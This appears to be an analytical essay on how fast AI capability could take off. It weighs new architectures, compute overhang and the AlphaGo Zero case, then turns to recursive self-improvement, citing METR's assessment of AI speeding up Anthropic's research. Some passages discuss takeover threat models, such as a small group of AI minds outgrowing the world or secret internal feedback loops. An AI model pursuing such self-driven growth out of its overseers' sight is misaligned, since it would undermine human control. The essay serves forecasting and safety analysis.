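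Suppose the old design's loss above the floor is $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the new design's is $bC^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than $\alpha$. If the old design uses compute $C$, let $C'$ be the amount with which the new design reaches the same loss. Then

$$b(C')^{-\beta} = aC^{-\alpha}, \qquad C' = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\alpha/\beta},$$

and the compute-equivalent gain is

$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

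If the exponents were equal, the power of $C$ would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. Because $\beta$ is larger, the gain grows with $C$. Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer, so the gain rises as $C^{0.28}$. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9.

The formula reproduces the two measured gains. Going from 3.4 to 2.5 above the floor takes an LSTM about 98 times as much compute, and $98^{0.28}$ is about 3.6. Multiplying 7.9 by 3.6 gives 28.5, close to the reported 29. This checks the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence for the formula, because the exponents come from the same experiments as the gains.

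The gains from one insight can therefore arrive gradually. If developers had invented nothing after 2017 and only trained larger Transformers each year, the Transformers' efficiency advantage over LSTMs of the same quality would still have grown. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that recent Transformers appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, which comes from mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. A forecaster who saw only the LSTM comparison might think that researchers were steadily making discoveries.

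### The same insight found late

If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2023 and developers had kept training larger LSTMs, the Transformer's full advantage at 2023 compute would have arrived with the first large model. The gain would have been about 1,309 if the designers also balanced model size and data correctly, or about 352 if they repeated the 2020 mistake in balancing them. In reality, the Transformer started with a gain of about 77, and the rest came as compute grew.

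Whether the late discovery would count as a jump depends on how fast everything else was improving. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. The table shows how many years of compute growth would match each gain, at that rate and at a much slower one.

| Discovery | Gain | Compute grows 4.1-fold a year | Compute doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
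| In 2017 | 77 | 3.1 years | 12.5 years |
| In 2023 | 1,309 | 5.1 years | 20.7 years |

At the faster rate, even the late Transformer's gain falls well short of ten years of progress, and other improvements to LSTMs would have reduced the figure further. A ten-year jump would require a roughly 1.3-million-fold gain. But if growth in compute had slowed to a doubling every two years before the discovery, either gain would pass AI Impacts' threshold. A new architecture is therefore more likely to cause a jump if progress with the old one has slowed.

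Byrnes predicts that his new design will need a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. This is less strange given that later Transformers would have had a similar advantage over the LSTM. However, Byrnes also expects his system to be far more capable than GPT-4, so its compute advantage at equal ability would be more than a thousandfold.

A very late discovery may be unlikely, since more compute also makes such an insight easier to find. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, argues that researchers usually compare a new idea with an old method that others have tuned for years, so poor tuning can hide a small gain. An idea that would give a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain at some larger scale, where even a clumsy version would win. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, Forethought suggests, a badly built one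 might be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and researchers would still notice.

That argument assumes that somebody tries the idea at large scale, but a design could look useless in small tests and still win easily in a large one. If we extend Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves to smaller amounts of compute, they cross at around $10^{13}$ FLOP, and below that the LSTM does better. The curves may not hold so far below the experiments. If a design did look useless in small tests but win in large ones, most of the surprise would come from its first large training run.

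Byrnes, by contrast, expects researchers to be able to train the new system fully on about ten chips, so its advantages would not depend on larger computers. If he is right, the growth of data centres does little to make the discovery easier, and researchers must have missed the idea for some other reason, such as its being hard to think of.

### How much was left to improve

Premise 2 also depends on how much people improve a design after they find it. Byrnes (2026) contrasts two views in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. His own view is that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The other is that a great many improvements are possible, which take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

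He thinks the history of language models supports quick convergence. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. He admits he has no experience training language models, and he doesn't consider the comparison very strong evidence about a future design.

Gundlach and colleagues' retro Transformer supports his view. Its scaling exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's 0.093. At 2023 compute, all the smaller innovations they counted, including mixture-of-experts, together improved efficiency by a factor of only 2.6. The retro version benefited from modern tuning and a good balance of model size and training data, so it was probably better than anything developers could have trained in 2017. Even so, most of the architecture's efficiency was there from the start.

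Language models still took years to become widely useful. The early Transformers were close to full efficiency, but they were far from full ability because developers had not yet built the data centres or collected the data to train large ones. The Transformer therefore came fairly close to satisfying premise 2 of the argument for a jump on efficiency, but failed premise 3, that the inputs are ready.

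Byrnes's estimates also leave more room for improvement when they include factors other than the learning algorithm. His example is nanochat, a small language model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes's rough guess is that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5, and better data for 8. The last three together give a hundredfold improvement on an architecture that already existed.

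He argues that a brain-like system would avoid much of this delay. It would not depend on training text, so developers would not need to spend a long time improving that text, and its low compute needs would let researchers run many experiments quickly. But the system's environment could also cause a delay. If it learns by acting in simulated worlds, for example, developers may have to spend years making those worlds rich enough, and early versions would stay weak until then.

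## How quickly a working architecture crosses the human range

Even if researchers find the missing architecture and its first version works well, a jump still requires that the compute, data and learning time it needs are ready (premise 3), and that a little more input carries the system across the human range (premise 4). How much counts as "a little" depends on what is already available. If a system needs 300 times as much compute to go from skilled to far better than anyone, and the compute used for each new model grows 4.1-fold a year, the crossing takes about four years. If the chips to supply that compute are already in a data centre, the crossing can take one training run.

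### Overhang in compute, data and knowledge

The search for an AGI design could create a compute overhang. AI Impacts considers an argument that finding a good design takes more computation than training a system, and training takes more than running it. When the search succeeds, developers would therefore have enough hardware to train many systems and run vast numbers of them. AI Impacts replies that, as with copying, this matters much less unless the new design is already far better than the software it replaces.

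It similarly argues that if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers should already be using a great deal of it, because they make cheap improvements first. The exception is an opportunity that appears suddenly, such as when somebody finds a missing algorithm. A compute overhang therefore produces a jump mainly when premise 1 is also true.

Data and knowledge can also accumulate. Language models could learn from decades of text that people had put online for other reasons. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go from the rules alone, used a residual network. Other researchers had already developed this design for recognising images. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues found in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that this kind of network added over 600 Elo points to AlphaGo.

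Some inputs can't be accumulated in advance. If a learner needs five rounds of two-year clinical trials to become good at designing drugs, and each round depends on what it learned from the one before, it will need ten years no matter how many chips it has or how unified its design is. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, played 4.9 million practice games in three days, because a computer can simulate Go exactly. Played one at a time, at two hours each, those games would have taken more than 1,100 years.

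### Finding, training and learning a field

Researchers have to find the design, train it, and then let the trained system learn each field it will work in. A long search only postpones a jump, and a long training run can hide one from the public until the developers release the result. Slow learning in each field is the real obstacle to a jump, because it spreads the gain over time on any broad measure.

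In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects the second and third steps to be short. He assumes that an AI could learn at least 100 times faster than a person, through faster hardware, many experiences in parallel and fewer human inefficiencies. At exactly 100 times the speed, twenty years of growing up would take about ten weeks, so his guess of a couple of weeks requires a factor closer to 500. He also argues that nobody would wait for a year-long training run if they could finish much sooner by first spending a few months speeding up the algorithm.

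He doesn't expect the resulting superintelligence to know everything. If its training had included nothing about cryptocurrency, he thinks it would spend a day reading and trying out code, which he equates to months or years of human study, and end up better than any expert. That is plausible for a subject whose facts are online and whose experiments run on a computer, but less so for surgery or running a particular factory, where much of the knowledge comes from unrecorded practice. Copies could practise in many workplaces at once and share what they learned, but they would still have to wait for patients to recover and machines to wear out.

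### Byrnes's challenge

Byrnes thinks a system at human level would not stay there, because its developers could improve it in several ways. They could give it more neurons, run it faster, make it more interested in ideas than in gossip and status, or strengthen whatever separates geniuses from everyone else. They could also copy it, let the copies communicate much faster than people can, and merge what each one learns.

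Byrnes anticipates a Christiano-style reply that if speed and copying are such easy sources of ability, developers will use them before human level to make up for some other weakness, and will have used them up by the time the system matches people. He answers that this can be true of any one ingredient but not all of them. He argues that something has to be slow, and challenges his critics to name an obstacle that leaves the design impressive but short of superintelligence.

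One commenter suggests that the human range may be wide, and that a system that learns from people, as humans do, may slow down once it has learned what they know. AI Impacts also leans toward thinking the range is wide, because people differ greatly in skill, but it would reconsider if somebody showed that the range is very narrow on some important dimension of ability.

### Greenblatt's bottleneck

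Greenblatt answers the challenge by saying that the slow part is improving efficiency, from about 1,000 times the brain's lifetime compute down to the brain's level. How many discoveries that requires depends on their size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and very occasionally about 10x. Closing a thousandfold gap would take 38 improvements of 1.2x, ten of 2x or three of 10x.

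We can compare the two forecasts by cost. A commenter on Byrnes's post estimates a human lifetime of computation at roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. Greenblatt also expects that once AIs match top humans, each tenfold increase in compute will add about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. At that rate, surpassing the best person by three standard deviations would take about 300 times more compute. The table applies this 300-fold increase to both starting points, although Byrnes would expect a smaller one.

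| | Byrnes | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to reach human level | $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $13,000 | $200 million |
| Compute after a further 300-fold increase | $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $9 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $4 million | $60 billion |

From Byrnes's starting point, even a 300-fold crossing would take less than a third of the compute that trained GPT-4, so anyone with a modest cluster could do it at once. From Greenblatt's, a large company could afford to match top experts but would find it very hard to go far beyond them without better algorithms or new chips. Their disagreement therefore depends less on the width of the human range than on how efficient the design is when it first produces impressive results. Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 is also uncertain. He later discussed these returns in Redwood Research's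 *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which he called more speculative than his usual work.

Byrnes thinks researchers will do the efficiency work early, while the design still seems irrelevant. A small group with a few chips would have good reason to do that work. But Greenblatt expects a company with an idle data centre to get impressive results first by running an inefficient version at enormous scale. He grants that the data centres built for language models would make this stage fast. After that, progress could depend on how quickly the world makes chips. Another commenter doubts that brains and chips should be compared by counting arithmetic operations, since brains also move information between a huge number of connections, which current chips do relatively badly.

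### AlphaGo Zero as a test

Byrnes compares the future AI he describes to AlphaZero, which learned from scratch. He says it took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human and very little more to make it strongly superhuman. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, is the best-documented case. It used one neural network to propose moves and evaluate positions. For each move, a search simulated 1,600 lines of play and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which made the next search stronger.

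Greenblatt estimates that between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, the program rose from about 2,400 Elo, roughly the level of the thousandth-best human, to about 4,000, somewhat above the best human. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 1,600 points below an opponent is expected to score about one point in 10,000 games.

Silver and colleagues show hourly ratings only in a graph, so Greenblatt's numbers are approximate, but other figures support the higher one. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, though in a tournament that allowed five seconds a move instead of the 0.4 seconds used for the training graph. The World Economic Forum (2017) put Ke Jie, then the best human player, at about 3,700. Human ratings come from different games, so the comparison with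 Ke Jie is also approximate.

The network crossed the human range quickly and continuously. DeepMind saved a new version every 1,000 training steps, and the three-day run had 700,000 steps, which works out to one version about every six minutes. It saved about 240 versions between hours 15 and 40, each on average less than 7 Elo points better than the one before. A 7-point lead gives an expected score of 51%.

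The four TPUs (Google's AI chips) often cited for AlphaGo Zero are the hardware it used to play matches, not to train. If a practice game lasts about 200 moves, 4.9 million games at 0.4 seconds a move take more than twelve years of searching. Finishing that in three days means running about 1,500 searches at once. The result supports Byrnes on how little extra time the crossing took, but the training used far more computing power than one gaming GPU provides.

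### Why one training curve overstates the speed

Going from hour 15 to hour 40 takes 2.7 times the compute. Greenblatt estimates the gain at about 1.9 standard deviations among Go players, or a little over 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. He thinks the true figure is lower.

The first is the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network. Developers lower it during a run, and performance often improves quickly when they do, because the network stops overshooting. A run planned to end at hour 15 would have lowered the rate by then, so it would have finished stronger than the long run was at hour 15.

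Network size matters in the same way. A network big enough to benefit from 72 hours of training is slow to use and may be too big for a 15-hour run. In later experiments with AlphaZero on two simpler board games, the best size grew steadily with the available compute. A fair comparison would use two runs, each with the best settings for its amount of compute. If a well-planned 15-hour run reached 2,900 Elo, the extra compute would have added 1,100 points instead of 1,600.

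In a longer run, DeepMind trained a network twice as deep on 29 million games over 40 days, using about twelve times the compute of the three-day run. The final program scored 5,185. Since the shorter run had passed 4,000, twelve times the compute added less than 1,200 points, whereas 2.7 times the compute within a single run had added 1,600. Greenblatt notes that the bigger network seems to have needed more compute to reach 2,400 and 4,000.

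Allowing for all this, he estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to 4 standard deviations of skill. He places a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above, and concludes that going from one to the other would take 30 to 300 times more compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, that would take 2.4 to 4 years. So even in Go, where practice is free and the rules are exact, premise 4 holds only if somebody already has the extra compute available.

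### What the public record of Go looked like

To find a jump, we have to compare the best system with the previous best, because a training run shows how one system learns. Greenblatt says that chess and Go programs took many years to cross the human range, and that programs using imitation and human rules of thumb came fairly close to the best players. In Go, Rémi Coulom introduced the search method behind modern programs in 2006. Programs that used it reached strong amateur level, but no program came close to beating a professional until AlphaGo beat one in October 2015.

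| Program | Result against people | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | None; announced in October 2017 | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Master was the new architecture's first public appearance, since it already had AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning method, though it also used human games and hand-made features. It gained 1,119 points in ten months, or 112 a month, close to the previous step's 119 a month. The unified design therefore continued the existing trend, and AlphaGo Zero fell below it, gaining a further 327 points over nine months. That trend was extremely steep, but it is weak evidence because it is based on two programs from one company. The biggest jump was probably AlphaGo Fan, which used separate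 networks for moves and positions and learned first from human games. DeepMind (2017) rated Crazy Stone, an earlier program, at only about 1,900.

AI Impacts also mentions a claim that AlphaZero was a jump in one system's ability to play several games. AI Impacts had not investigated the claim, and asked whether anybody had previously tried hard to improve that ability.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

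In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of his 2008 debate with Hanson. Hanson had said that accumulated knowledge matters more than architecture, but AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and got better. Hanson had also expected an AI company to depend on parts from a wide market, but a single laboratory built AlphaGo Zero, and the system was simpler than earlier ones. Go programs had also gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing all of them in two years, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have lost money betting against such speed.

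The experiments support part of this. Merging the two networks into one added about 600 Elo points, on top of the 600 from the residual design. DeepMind also trained the same architecture on human games, and that version was better at first, which fits Greenblatt's view that imitation produces useful weak systems sooner. But the self-taught version overtook it within 24 hours of training, as we would expect if Byrnes is right that a learner can succeed without imitation.

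Hanson replied that the question had always been whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the whole economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of computer science's many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Most real problems, he argued, need complicated combinations of such tools, and he saw no reason to think AlphaGo Zero was the last one anybody would need. He estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

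Yudkowsky expected an objection that Go is a closed system where a program can practise against itself. He answered that people had the same rules and still needed centuries. That is a good reply about how fast a machine can learn once it has the information, but it doesn't address cases where the information is missing. AlphaGo Zero had what it needed, because it could test any move at once and always knew who had won. Hanson's picture also has problems, because language models have since learned a wide range of subjects through one procedure, without engineers combining a separate tool for each. But they learned from an enormous amount of human text, so their success isn't evidence that a learner starting from nothing could cross the human range throughout the economy.

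### Davidson's compute gap

Davidson's framework, from January 2023, turns premise 4 into a number. It ranks AI systems by *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and asks how much more a system needs to automate all human tasks than to automate 20% of them. If that gap is $G$ factors of ten and effective compute grows by $g$ factors of ten a year, the crossing takes

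$$T = \frac{G}{g}.$$

Davidson used several rough considerations to estimate the gap between 20% and 100% at one to nine factors of ten, with the most weight around four. Existing systems used about $10^{24}$ FLOP, and an earlier Open Philanthropy report, known as Bio Anchors, gave a median estimate of $10^{35}$ for human-level AI. Existing systems seemed well short of 20%, so the gap was probably no more than nine factors of ten. Brain size suggested a much smaller gap, because the brains of more and less capable people differ in size by less than a factor of ten. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about two factors of ten and seemed smaller than the step from 20% to 100%.

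At one factor of ten a year, a gap of four factors of ten takes four years to cross. The model's estimate of about three years also accounts for AI speeding up research. The forecast dates from early 2023, and some of its inputs soon looked wrong. Davidson guessed that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034, but within months that seemed far too late. Byrnes's figure for GPT-4, $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, is twenty times the model's starting point. These errors affect when the crossing begins more than how long it lasts, which depends mainly on $G$ and $g$.

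In this model, a new architecture would be a sudden rise in effective compute. A thousandfold gain, about what the Transformer might have brought if it had arrived late, is three factors of ten. That would cross the whole human range at once if $G$ were two. If $G$ were four, it would leave one factor of ten, which would take a year of ordinary growth.

Neither view of architecture determines $G$. Some jobs may be a million times harder than others for one general learner to learn. A bundle may have a small gap if its parts all become good enough at about the same time, although for parts that engineers write by hand, the gap would have to be measured in research effort instead of compute. In either case, people can begin to measure $G$ by testing a series of systems on real jobs and recording how much each increase in resources improves performance. For example, if a hundredfold increase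 in effective compute raised the share of tasks AI can do from 20% to 50%, the remaining half would need more than another thousandfold increase at the same rate. The last tasks could need much more than that, or they could all depend on one missing skill, in which case AI could become able to do them all at about the same time.

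## Self-improvement as a separate source of speed

In Davidson's model, the faster effective compute grows, the less time AI takes to cross the human range. If AI does some of the research behind that growth, better AI makes effective compute grow faster. This process, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, is called *recursive self-improvement*.

The self-improvement route to a fast takeoff doesn't depend on a unified architecture. Any AI that helps with AI research can contribute, including a bundle of separate programs that write code, design chips and check results.

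People use the term "self-improvement" very differently. Staff at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, note that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require growth faster than exponential, or research that runs without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "full recursive self-improvement" for systems that can build their own successors. Self-improvement in the weakest sense began years ago, but that is little evidence of how fast it will go.

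### Low resistance or rising effort

Bostrom's formula for the rate of improvement divides optimization power by recalcitrance, so AI can improve quickly because it is easy to improve, as Byrnes expects, or because the effort put into improving it keeps rising, as in the scenario *AI 2027*. Suppose AI needs another two million person-years of research to reach superintelligence, which is in the range Byrnes attributes to *AI 2027*. A company with 2,000 researchers would need a thousand years. To finish in one year, it would need a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, eventually doing the work of almost two million more researchers. But if Byrnes's upper estimate of 30 person-years is right, the same company could finish in less than a week without a feedback loop, provided it could divide the work that finely.

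In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that Yudkowsky overemphasizes self-improvement. Byrnes thinks an AI that excels at AI research will have competence that extends to every other field, so the critical period will already be over.

He also considers the objection that language models might themselves discover the architecture he thinks is missing. He expects them to be useful research tools, like search engines or software libraries, and he isn't sure it matters who makes the discovery, because he is interested in what happens afterwards. But it would affect the size of the jump, because AI that could make such a discovery would probably have sped up progress with the old design too, so the new design would be fewer years ahead of the trend.

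A feedback loop isn't strictly a jump, as AI Impacts points out, but secrecy can make it look like one. At 100 times the old pace, ten years' worth of progress takes about five weeks. If a company releases nothing during those weeks, outsiders see a ten-year jump, even though each internal version was only slightly better than the last.

AI Impacts also objects that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely go fast and far enough to dominate the world. It would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth.

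### UberTool

Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky with a loop of this kind. He writes that one tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. These relationships can form a circle. For example, a better compiler can help programmers write better chip-design software, which helps engineers design faster chips, and the compiler then runs faster on those chips. Hanson thought such circles contribute to ordinary progress and occasionally set off a storm of mutual improvement. But he thought these storms usually end quickly, and he counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

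He then imagined UberTool, a company that asks a venture capitalist for money. It has found a set of tools that improve one another and plans to develop them in private until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. The tools are a bundle of skills that improves itself, so no single tool has to be a general learner.

Hanson used Engelbart's team to test whether such a plan could work. By 1962, Engelbart understood in some detail what such tools would look like, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that even a demonstration of modern software would have helped much, because the team would still have lacked the many small insights that he thought most tools need. He asked why a small group of AI minds should be more likely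 to take over the world than UberTool.

Yudkowsky answered partly that AI would feed its output back into itself faster, but Hanson didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human tool teams. Engelbart's failure is only one case, and his tools may have sped up too little of the team's work. A mouse and a shared document save time at the screen, but people still have to decide what to build and find out whether it works.

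### Why the last research tasks matter most

Suppose a research project takes one year, and AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast. That share now takes $f/s$ of a year and the rest still takes $1-f$, so

$$\text{total speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of work sped up | Speed-up if $s = 100$ | Limit as $s$ grows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2x | 2x |
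| 90% | 9x | 10x |
| 99% | 50x | 100x |
| 100% | 100x | None |

The slowest part of the work limits the overall pace, as in the minimum model of a bundle. When AI has sped up 99% of the work about a hundredfold, the last 1% accounts for about half of the time still needed. Speeding up that 1% as well doubles the pace, the same gain as from speeding up the first 50%.

Architecture can still affect how quickly $f$ approaches 1. A general learner might pick up the last few tasks through more training, while a system made of separate tools might need engineers to build a new tool for each one. But if those tasks depend on something other than skill, such as waiting for chips, a unified design is held up too.

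Experiments are a likely bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If waiting for experiments takes 30% of a project and AI can't shorten the wait, research can't go more than 3.3 times faster. If AI chooses experiments so well that half as many are enough, the limit rises to 6.7 times. Nobody knows how far good judgement can replace experiments, and the paper reports that an attempt to measure this was inconclusive. Companies can also use revenue from better AI to buy more chips, but that feedback loop is slower.

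The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks. Suppose a project would take a year without AI, and AI does half of the work 100 times as fast, which makes the whole project about twice as fast. The researchers then find a way to replace half of the remaining slow work with simulations, although this requires six times as much fast work as before. The slow work now takes 0.25 of a year and the fast work takes 0.03, so the project is 3.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. Researchers can therefore reduce a bottleneck by switching to tasks that AI does quickly.

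But switching tasks can also make AI's contribution look larger than it is, since researchers may do many tasks that take little effort but that they would previously have considered a waste of time. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can only reach the low ones. The robot may pick a large share of the harvest at first and add little after that.

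A similar limit can apply to what the research produces. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute needed can never fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve holds it back.

### When the loop sustains itself

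A company that automates all of its research might do research 100 times faster and then stay at that pace. Self-improvement keeps accelerating progress only if each doubling of software quality shortens the time to the next, without more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues measure software quality by algorithmic efficiency, $A$, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same ability. Suppose $A$ grows at a rate proportional to $A^E$. Each doubling then takes $2^{1-E}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next ones go as follows:

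| $E$ | Second doubling | First five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 95 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 60 months |
| 1.3 | 9.7 months | 41 months |

The loop therefore sustains itself only if $E$ is greater than 1. If $E$ stayed at 1.3 forever, software quality would become infinite after about 64 months, so in practice $E$ would have to fall eventually, for example because chips or data became scarce.

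Two effects add up to $E$. The first is how existing algorithms affect the search for new ones, which usually gets harder as people find the easy ideas. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this effect alone is well below 1. The second is the loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which discovers algorithms faster. For $E$ to reach 1, the loop has to make up the difference.

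Full automation doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good claimed in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and would unquestionably cause such an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number to compare the strength of the self-improvement feedback with how quickly research gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. This can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid without this compounding if researchers are productive.

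Past progress may also overstate how well the loop would work with a fixed stock of chips, since some of the best algorithms help much more at large scale. According to Forethought, Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2025, but only a 155-fold gain if compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. With compute fixed at that level, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. But Forethought adds that researchers with much larger computers may discover algorithms that nobody can find today, so a loop that starts later could be stronger.

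### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, and that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. If one more point on the index raises research productivity by a fraction $u$, the loop sustains itself when

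$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} \times 6.5 \times u > 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u > 0.15.$$

The 6.5 expresses the same relationship between compute and the index in natural logarithms. Each index point therefore has to make research about 15% more productive.

The paper compares this with the productivity gains that Anthropic's engineers reported. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the reported gain is about 9% a point, compounded, and the true figure is probably lower. The paper concludes that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain themselves but appear to be getting stronger.

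That conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Replacing the first $\ln 3$ with $\ln 10$ lowers the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. If research effort has instead grown much faster than threefold, the threshold is higher than 15%.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

According to Anthropic's self-reported figures, AI does a growing part of its research. The company says its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

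*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led under 1% of this work in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude did that 26% instantly and didn't help with anything else, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the figure doesn't measure the total speed-up. In September, Anthropic found that its progress had not shown a sustained twofold acceleration.

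In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached nearly the opposite result. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's uncertain estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, progress without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

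*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's assessment, says that without the unreleased models, the data could also fit a single step up at Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up research but said it is hard to tell by how much.

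A new training method can speed up progress without AI having done the research, so a faster trend isn't enough to show that the self-improvement loop sustains itself. Epoch AI attributes an earlier acceleration mainly to reasoning models, whose scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. On Cunningham and colleagues' main assumptions, doubling research productivity is enough to pass the threshold for a self-sustaining loop if the newer model scores less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. This is the strongest hint of such a loop but also the least reliable, because the figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people can overestimate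 how much AI helps them. In a separate METR survey (2026), METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew that perceived and measured productivity had differed in the past.

Individual productivity can rise 12-fold while a company progresses only 1.9 times as fast. In the bottleneck formula, this would happen if AI made 52% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

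Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities used in such tasks "narrow" and distinguish them from the "broad" abilities that matter to the economy. AI could become much better at optimizing code, and so speed up its own development, while improving more slowly at running a business. The loop would then sustain itself in the laboratory without a similar acceleration in economic output, unless the faster research also improved the broad abilities.

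## What human origins show about single mechanisms and sudden change

Both sides of the takeoff debate cite human evolution because it is the only known case of general intelligence producing a technological civilisation. AI Impacts calls the argument for a jump "Hominid variation". The argument is that little evolutionary time separates humans from other hominids, yet humans are vastly more successful in certain ways, so the returns to intelligence may have risen abruptly near the human level. AI researchers might encounter the same rise.

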